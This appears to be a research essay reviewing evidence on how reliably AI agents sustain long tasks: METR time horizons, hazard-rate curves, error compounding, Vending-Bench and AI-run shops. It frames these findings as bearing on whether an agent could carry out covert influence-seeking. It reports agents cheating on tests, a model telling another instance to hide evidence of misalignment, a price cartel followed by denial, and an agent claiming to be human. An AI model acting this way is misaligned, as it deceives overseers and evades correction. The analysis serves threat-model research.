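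None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about strong models, which is why that interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR also suspects that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating may depend on the test setup as well as the model.

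METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess a single model, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, the result isn't independent evidence for the trend. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, though it says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

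The usual rule of scoring every exploit as a failure could be misleading for covert influence-seeking. An agent trying to gain access it shouldn't have is not bound by a task's rules, and it may need the skill of finding flaws in its surroundings, which this rule leaves out. But getting at a test's answers does not show that an agent could do weeks of work inside a company, and METR detected the attempts it scored, so the 270-hour figure does not measure how long Sol could sustain a covert effort. METR also learned from OpenAI of incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found the openness of this behaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse, but said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less visibly.

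### How errors in the human times affect the trend

Errors in the human times affect both the horizons and their growth rate, but not equally. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, whereas the reanalysis lets it vary to account for the small number of people timed on each task, the people who failed, and the tasks for which METR had only an estimate.

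The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's listed times leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, equivalent to one to two months of growth at a doubling every 3.6 months. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to a little over four months of growth. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times, without any systematic error, widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%.

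This supports METR's claim that it knows the horizon's growth rate better than its length. But the check covers only the human times and keeps the same tasks. METR's change of tasks in January shifted the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, and the choice of starting date shifted it by more than half.

ErnestScribbler also raises a possible bias that the published data can't test. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have, so METR's listed times would understate the length of the long tasks, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. If METR's times are right for tasks of a few minutes but only half the true length for tasks of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of about 24 hours, and the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 would be 4.0 months instead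 of 4.6. If METR has overestimated the long tasks, growth has been slower than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would test the first possibility.

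## How the chance of failure builds up over a task

An agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly what Faisal reports for the best current models, has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working week. The agent already has some chance of completing a task that takes a person a year if the success rate falls slowly beyond the horizon, but practically none if it falls quickly.

Researchers have studied this with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines keep running. A survival curve gives the chance that an agent gets through a given length of task without failing, with length measured by the time a human would take. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is 2% per hour, an agent that has got through ten hours of a task without failing has a 2% chance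 of failing in the eleventh.

METR's data fit this framework only by analogy. A clinical trial records when each patient died, but METR records only whether each run passed, not when the agent went wrong. Researchers therefore build the survival curve from success rates on separate tasks of different lengths, treating a four-hour task as a longer version of a one-hour task.

### A constant hazard

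The simplest possibility is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as an explanation of METR's original results. The survival curve is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. With a 40-hour half-life, the hazard is about 1.7% per hour from start to finish.

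Ord expects this because a long task may be a chain of smaller ones, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 50% chance of getting through Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of getting through both. In general, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. It doesn't matter how finely we divide the work, because six ten-minute steps carry the same total risk as one hour-long step.

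If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted 32%, given how noisy the measurements were. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He made no formal comparison and called the evidence suggestive.

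People did not follow the pattern. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes. But he also pointed out that METR's chart pools people of different ability, which can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. In a footnote, he warned that pooling easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the agents' curves.

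### A falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard changes by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The extra number κ (kappa) sets how the hazard changes over a task. When κ is 1, the formula reduces to Ord's. When κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part as it wears out. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first.

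Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, and took this to mean that agents become more reliable as they work through a task. The people in METR's data had a κ of about 0.37, so their hazard appeared to fall even faster. Better models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warned that the estimates for weak models, which fail almost at once, are unreliable.

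This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he wrote that he was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's κ was not closer to the human one. He had been quite sure it would be, because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

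Hamilton finds that κ hardly changes as models improve. This matches a point in the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. If a new model cuts the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task, all its horizons grow by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, newer models probably have a lower hazard throughout a task, not only in its early stages.

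METR's formula, the log-logistic curve S = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), also implies a falling hazard when β is 1 or less. At long task lengths, this hazard falls much faster than the Weibull hazard. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models, and each curve fitted seven better. METR compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and using the rest to predict an agent's results on it. The Weibull curve did about as well as the usual log-logistic one, and a log-logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best. The two curves nearly coincide where METR has plenty of data, so a good fit there gives little reason to trust either one far beyond that range.

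### A year-long task with a 40-hour horizon

A working year is 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour horizon. With a constant hazard, the chance of finishing a year-long task is 2^(−50), or about one in 10^15. With a Weibull curve and κ = 0.7, 50^0.7 is about 15.5, so the chance is 2^(−15.5), or about 2 in 100,000. With a log-logistic curve and β = 0.8, 50^0.8 is about 23, so the chance is 1/24, or about 4%.

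| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 12.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 50% horizon | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Chance of finishing a month's work (160 hours) | 6% | 16% | 25% |
| Chance of finishing six months' work (960 hours) | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 600 | 7% |
| Chance of finishing a year's work (2,000 hours) | 1 in 10^15 | 2 in 100,000 | 4% |
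| Hazard per hour at the end of the year | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The estimates for a month's work differ by a factor of four, and those for a year's work by a factor of about 40 trillion. The gap widens because an agent with a constant hazard still has a 1.7% risk of failing each hour by the end of the year, while on the log-logistic curve the hourly risk has fallen to a fortieth of that (last row).

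The Weibull result also depends heavily on κ. Hamilton's range for leading models includes both 0.6 and 0.9, but the chance of finishing the year is 7 in 10,000 with a κ of 0.6 and 7 in 100 billion with a κ of 0.9. The log-logistic result changes much less, from 9% with a β of 0.6 to 2% with a β of 1.

Which of the three curves is most optimistic depends on the chance of success required. For a 10% chance of finishing a year's work, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 600 hours with a constant hazard, 360 with the Weibull curve and 125 with the log-logistic curve. For an 80% chance, it would need about 6,200, 10,100 and 11,300 hours respectively. Compared with the other two curves, a constant hazard therefore makes a small chance of success look much harder to reach and a high chance somewhat easier.

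In this example the Weibull and log-logistic curves give similar 99% horizons, partly because the chosen κ and β describe slightly different agents. The Weibull curve is steeper at 40 hours. If we raise β to 0.97 so that both curves are equally steep there, the log-logistic 99% horizon becomes 21 minutes, almost four times the Weibull one. The gap is larger for the curves fitted to METR's data, where Ord gives a Weibull 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizons are very uncertain.

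No data reach anywhere near 2,000 hours. When METR compared the curves in March 2026, its longest task took people 30 hours or less, and METR acknowledged that nothing meaningfully constrained the curve at long task lengths. It added longer tasks in November, but these still fall far short of 2,000 hours. Hamilton also estimated that telling the curves apart at a failure rate as low as 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

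The link between human time and difficulty could also change for longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty mostly did rise this way, but it hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay the same for longer tasks. If difficulty levelled off again beyond 40 hours, an agent could go from week-long tasks to month-long ones with little improvement. If it rose more steeply, all three curves could be too optimistic.

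### Why unequal tasks make the hazard seem to fall

Hamilton's κ and METR's β describe success across many different tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that a curve of success across tasks cannot show how the hazard changes during any one task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The hazard is constant in both kinds, but the agent's half-life is 160 hours on easy tasks and ten hours on hard ones. On ten-hour tasks, it succeeds 96% of the time if they are easy and 50% if they are hard, or 73% overall. On 100-hour tasks, the rates are 65% and 0.1%, or about 32% overall. The agent's overall 50% horizon is 30 hours, and a constant hazard with that horizon would give a success rate of only 10% at 100 hours. The hazard is constant within each task, but it appears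 to fall in the overall rates because the successes on longer tasks are almost all on easy ones.

Demographers see the same effect in human mortality. Frail people tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if no individual's risk falls. Ord made this point about agents in a 2025 footnote, and Hamilton also said that task length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in METR's data.

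Let k be the Weibull number for the hazard within a single task, and κ the number for the curve across tasks. Zhao finds that if tasks differ in difficulty by the same amount at every length, a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. With a β of 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the curve across tasks would be the same. Similarly, a κ of 0.6 from a Weibull fit shows only that k is at least 0.6. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but made some tasks much harder than others. The Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's range for leading models.

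So κ values below 1 show that a model with a constant hazard and equally hard tasks is wrong, which makes one in 10^15 a poor estimate for a randomly chosen year-long task. But they are not good evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

### What two runs of the same task can show

Repeated runs can help to separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a ten-hour task expose the agent to as much total hazard as one run of an equally hard 20-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed therefore equals the chance that the long run succeeds.

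If the hazard falls during a task, the second ten hours of a 20-hour run are safer than the first ten, so a single run would have to last longer than 20 hours to be as risky as two separate ten-hour runs. If the hazard rises, a single run shorter than 20 hours would be as risky as the two. The same comparison holds for easy tasks and for hard ones, so it also holds for their average if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

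To apply this to METR's data, Zhao plots two curves against task length, one for the chance that a single run succeeds and one for the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed. The two-run curve falls to any given success rate at a shorter task length. If the two curves reach the same rate at lengths that differ by a factor of two, the hazard is constant. A larger factor indicates a falling hazard, and a smaller one a rising hazard. In Zhao's model the factor is 2^(1/k).

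The test has to detect small differences. With a β of 0.8 and a task at the agent's 50% horizon, both runs succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if the hazard is constant and 43% if k is 2. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed 50% of the time.

In METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen only about 60% of the time if METR's curve gave the right success rate for every task and runs were independent. Like METR's test of GPT-5, the higher observed figure is strong evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty for a particular agent. The more they differ, the more steeply the chance of success has to fall with length within each task to produce the curve that METR observes across tasks.

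Zhao's analysis suggests that the hazard rises over a task. For the typical leading model, the factor was about 1.3 on METR's original task set and 1.4 on the enlarged one. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was also about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9. Clear evidence of a falling hazard would require an interval entirely above two, and no model had one in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence. On the original task set, the intervals for all five leading models were entirely below two, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times.

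These results depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task have to be independent once we allow for its difficulty. If a faulty server spoils several runs at once, they agree for a reason that has nothing to do with the task, and the hazard seems to rise. Zhao compared runs from different batches to reduce this problem, but that doesn't remove faults that several batches share. Zhao's test for excess agreement within a batch would usually miss a correlation of 0.1.
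- The spread of difficulty has to be the same at every length, and METR must not have repeated hard, long tasks more often than others.
- The log-logistic curve has to describe success across tasks correctly. Zhao tried a more flexible curve, but its intervals were too wide to be informative.
- A longer task has to behave like a shorter one that continues. If longer tasks are instead harder from the first minute, the same numbers can appear without any rise in the hazard as the agent works.

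The enlarged task set gives weaker support. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of its ten leading models had intervals entirely below two. Only five had enough runs from different batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those passed. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten had an interval entirely below two. Most of the longest tasks in the set have only estimated times, so the result for recent models depends heavily on researchers' estimates. Random error in recorded human times would typically hide a rising hazard, but systematic error in the estimates could have a different effect.

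*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also calls for caution because it is a single-author preprint produced largely with AI. Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematics, wrote the code and drafted the text, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. Readers don't need to trust the paper to accept that a curve across tasks can't reveal a falling hazard, because the argument follows from long-established results and anyone can reproduce it with two kinds of task. The evidence for a rising hazard does depend on the paper's code and assumptions. Zhao has published the code, and someone else should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

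Better data would come from observing the same task at several lengths, or from experiments that count errors step by step.

### How unequal difficulty affects the 80% horizon

The spread of difficulty also makes it less clear what an 80% horizon is. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Moss treated models as the students and tasks as the questions, and let each task be easier or harder than expected from the time it takes a human.

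This gives two 80% horizons. The first, which Moss calls typical, is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The second, which he calls marginal, is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on an average task, and β is 0.8. If a task is as hard as an average one ten times longer, the success rate falls by 41 points to 39%. If it is as easy as an average one ten times shorter, the rate rises by only 16 points to 96%. At a 50% success rate, the gain and the loss are equal, so the two horizons are the same.

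In Moss's model, the typical 80% horizon is longer than the marginal one by roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was about 21 minutes and the marginal one was less than a minute. METR's figure was 15 minutes. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, or a year's growth at 3.6 months per doubling.

Moss first concluded that METR had reported something close to the typical horizon and had therefore overstated the 80% horizon about tenfold. METR's researchers disputed this in the comments. They fit their curve to every run on every task, including the unusually hard ones, so the spread of difficulty already makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's figure was the typical horizon, but did not accept that it was the marginal one.

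METR's researchers have the stronger case in that dispute, but it doesn't settle how long the marginal horizon is. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model with the same marginal definition but found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The statistician's main guess was that the result differs from Moss's because Moss treats errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. Two sensible analyses of nearly the same data therefore put the 80% horizon on opposite sides of METR's figure.

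A covert effort is a particular task, not a random draw from METR's set, so even a perfect estimate of an agent's horizon across that set might not apply to it. The log-logistic estimate of a 4% chance of success at a year's work, like the 50% success rate at an agent's horizon, probably reflects differences between tasks more than chance on each attempt. Running 100 copies on one task would therefore help much less than if each copy had an independent 4% chance. An agent that could choose among many ways of gaining influence might find one that happens to suit it. But if every way is unusually hard for its length, for instance because a single mistake can't be undone, even the Weibull estimate of 2 in 100,000 could be too high.

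## What happens to agents in very long runs

To find out when a run goes wrong, which METR's data don't record, researchers build tasks from many small steps and score each one. The simplest model of such a run needs only the step accuracy p, which is the chance of getting a step right. If p stays the same throughout and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n, which falls to one half at

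n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy that is 69 steps, at 99.9% about 690 and at 99.99% about 6,900.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain why progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long ones. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. If the agent that adds an unneeded permission to its own account every week for six months needs 20 steps each time, it must complete 520 steps. Its chance of doing so without an error is 0.5% at 99% accuracy, 59% at 99.9% and 95% at 99.99%.

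### What recovery changes

Agents can often repair their errors. When a program crashes, for example, an agent can read the error message and fix the faulty line. If it catches 90% of its errors before they do lasting damage, only one in ten can derail the run, so it can complete ten times as many steps. The table gives the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

| Step accuracy | Repairs no errors | Repairs 90% | Repairs 99% |
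|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 | 69,000 | 690,000 |

An agent that eventually repairs every error can succeed about as often in very long runs as in shorter ones. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of steps and, while something is wrong, has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and fixing it. An error then lasts five steps on average, and the chance that something is wrong at any moment is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%. If only the final state counts, this agent succeeds about 95% of the time, whether the run lasts a hundred steps or a million.

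An agent's success in a long run therefore depends mainly on how often it makes errors that it never notices or can't undo. Covert influence-seeking probably involves more of these errors than software work does, because an agent can rerun a program that failed but can't take back an email that revealed its plan.

### When errors lead to more errors

The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The open models tested came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time.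 But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

Both the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it could explain this fall. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its own earlier errors are in its context. It may occur because language models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue,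 and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over plausible continuations, and that a model works out each answer afresh when it can't see its earlier reasoning. They also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result implies that it gets about 99.99% of steps right, but a model can do these additions in any order, which makes them easier than steps that each depend on the last.

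Today's leading agents all reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form probably limits them much less than it limited 2024 models. The experiments don't rule out subtler versions, such as an agent reasoning carefully from a wrong conclusion it recorded in its notes.

### What an agent loses track of

To keep a running total, a model has to look something up, do arithmetic and remember the result. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored skills like these separately. Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning, worked through a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to add two numbers, report whether the record's code had come up before, and increase a counter by one.

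Over 20 runs on each of two machines, the counter never went wrong, and errors in the sums stayed at about 0.4% per step on the first machine. The model got worse at recognising repeats, where the risk of a first mistake rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second half. Part of the rise came from harder questions, since a code from 300 records earlier can come up only late in the run. The rest came from false alarms, in which the model mistook new codes for old ones. There was one false alarm in the first half of the runs on that machine and 39 in the second half.

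Serval then put a block of irrelevant text before every record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs on each machine, while accuracy on the sums barely changed. A list of the codes so far helped the model recognise repeats but broke the counter in every run. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier answers, and in all 20 runs the model continued counting from the wrong number. When Serval stated the correct count before every record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. Of 15 runs that had gone wrong with the irrelevant text, eight recovered for at least five steps after one reminder, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

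In this kind of drift, the agent keeps working competently from a stored record that has become false, and none of its later steps correct it. The experiment tested only one small model on one artificial task, and reasoning might well prevent this particular failure. But the remedy that worked depended on someone who knew the true count. An agent with a hidden plan would have nobody to correct its record of what it had done, what it had told each person, and which accounts it controlled.

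### Shorter histories and added notes

Shortening an agent's history can help or hurt, because it removes old errors along with information that the agent still needs. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns reduced self-conditioning. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, studied tasks where agents had to carry information forward, and found that success fell more steeply with length when agents kept only recent turns and a carried-over state than when they kept the full history. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, most of them small or old by now, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

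On Mittal's most agent-like task, the agent follows a hidden chain in which each lookup reveals the next link. DeepSeek-V3 always completed chains of two and four links, but its success rate fell to 67% at eight links and 27% at sixteen. No model completed sixteen-link chains more than a third of the time.

Mittal also claims that the hazard rises during a run, because average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This is weak evidence, because the average includes runs that had already gone wrong, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered from a first error. Average accuracy would therefore fall even if the chance of a first error were the same at every step. The study's projections also don't follow from its own formula. At its average step accuracy of 61%, the chance of eight correct steps in a row is about 2%, but Mittal gives 42%. The study therefore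 adds little to Zhao's case for a rising hazard. Serval measures the hazard properly and finds that it rises, though only for one skill in one small model.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, the longest of which would take a person two hours or more. Adding a memory of earlier steps either made no difference to results on long tasks or made them worse, for all ten models. The paper also reports meltdowns, in which an agent stops making orderly progress and calls tools haphazardly, in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. Khanal and colleagues think stronger models melt down more because they attempt more ambitious strategies. But their detector measures how varied the last five tool calls were, so it may also flag busy stretches of legitimate work.

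### Where failed runs go wrong

Errors that an agent never repairs matter most in a long run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced these errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The fault that caused the failure typically occurred only 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of cases it was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 26% it was a fact or result that an agent had invented.

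In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, like the checker that noted some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents retried or made a new plan in 34 runs, but they usually changed their next action while keeping the belief that had led to the last one, and none of these responses completely removed the false information.

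Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a run from outside their sample, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These numbers do not show how often agents recover from errors, because the sample contains only failed runs. Faults also seem to enter early partly because the runs continue long after the fatal decision. Wang and colleagues express the position of that decision as a share of the whole run, so 81 turns of waiting afterwards make it look earlier. Claude, an AI model, did all the annotation. In the runs that also had a human label, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that label 59% of the time, but nobody has yet repeated the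 annotation by hand.

The study shows why restarting an agent may not help. Going back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the plan, the brief or the rule for when to stop was at fault, and the agent would have followed it again. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) reports the same problem in an automated research system, where a restarted agent resumes the conversation in which it had decided to stop and mostly repeats the decision.

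### A simulated year in business

All these runs are short compared with a campaign of several months. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected about 2,500 runs on coding, terminal and biology tasks, which average between 10 and 33 steps. The start-up Andon Labs tests agents over thousands of steps by having them run a simulated vending machine. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson, point out in *Vending-Bench* (2025) that the test measures an ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require.

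In the original version, the agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, found suppliers, ordered stock by email and set prices. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its history but could keep notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who played for five hours. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Sonnet tried to stock goods before they had been delivered, wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure, and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

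Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the point when the history no longer fit in the model's context, so forgetting alone can't explain them. Sonnet also wrote long daily summaries into its notes and never read them again.

That was in early 2025. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had $8,018. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so an agent that made an irreparable error on even 0.1% of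 its messages would usually have collapsed.

The failures in the weaker runs now look more like bad shopkeeping. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before settling what to order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

A simulated year involves much less than a year of work, though. If a person needed one minute per message, the run would take 50 to 100 hours, and many of the simulated days are similar. A bad order costs some money, but the next order can be better. Recovery helps most on this kind of task, so a steady year of running the vending machine is weaker evidence than it seems about how agents would handle a single chain of work in which each step depends on earlier ones.

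Vending-Bench also has a competitive version, in which agents run rival machines and can email each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 arranged a price cartel, steered competitors to expensive suppliers, and several simulated months later denied having done so. In a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). A covert effort would require, among other things, keeping up a false story for months. Claude's denial is ambiguous evidence of that ability, because an agent that had lost its record of the episode would have denied it too.

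In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the business is harder to run. One agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days, with a shared warehouse, a three-day wait for deliveries, stock that expires and a charge for every visit to a machine. The simulator draws on real sales records. Of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, four earned less than a fixed set of stock-control rules. Shi and colleagues attribute this to attempts at impossible actions, poor management of stock already ordered, and a failure to use feedback to improve policies. The agents had a notebook that stayed intact when the software condensed their history, so simple forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study did not test Astra or Opus 5.

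### Agents in real shops

An agent running a real business also has to deal with people who try to take advantage of it. The first agent that Andon Labs ran in Anthropic's offices, named Claudius, lost money, gave staff steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A later one at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Neither agent took months to fail, because people found its weaknesses and exploited them.

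In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the goods and hired two employees. It also failed to schedule anyone for the opening day but found a worker at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The founders signed the lease and helped with permits. A reporter who visited in September found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. A café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, did well in its first weeks, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

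Profit is a poor measure of coherence here, because the founders never expected the San Francisco shop to make money, and its rent alone is $90,000 a year. Luna's recovery on opening day is more informative, since Luna fixed a lapse it had failed to prevent. But Andon Labs watches these agents closely and steps in when necessary, so we can't tell from the shops how long an agent would last if left alone, let alone if it had something to hide.

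### What better models fix, and what depends on notes

Better models have fixed much of this. Reasoning removed self-conditioning on simple sums, larger models handled long histories better, and the best agents no longer stop running a vending machine halfway through the year. Better judgement would probably also keep agents from trusting dishonest suppliers.

Other failures depend on what information reaches the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes between the length of a task, the amount of text a model can attend to, and whether the system keeps information between sessions. An agent can have a huge context but no memory between sessions, or a small context and good notes. If the notes omit a promise made in March, a more capable model in June may have no way to discover it.

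In principle, the length of a run need not be an obstacle. *LEAPS* (2026), a set of tests of long-context ability, points out that an agent tracking the current state of something needs only a fixed amount of memory, however long the history. For example, it can update a bank balance after each payment and forget the payments. The hard part in a hidden campaign would be knowing in advance which details will matter, such as an excuse given to one colleague that another may later ask about. For ordinary long jobs, *Staying on Task* (2026) recommends bookkeeping: permanent labels for each item, regular checkpoints and smaller units of work. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a comparison of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens, in which agents at first improved faster than repeated fresh attempts but eventually fell behind them. Passing work between several shorter runs could therefore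 be better than using one long run.

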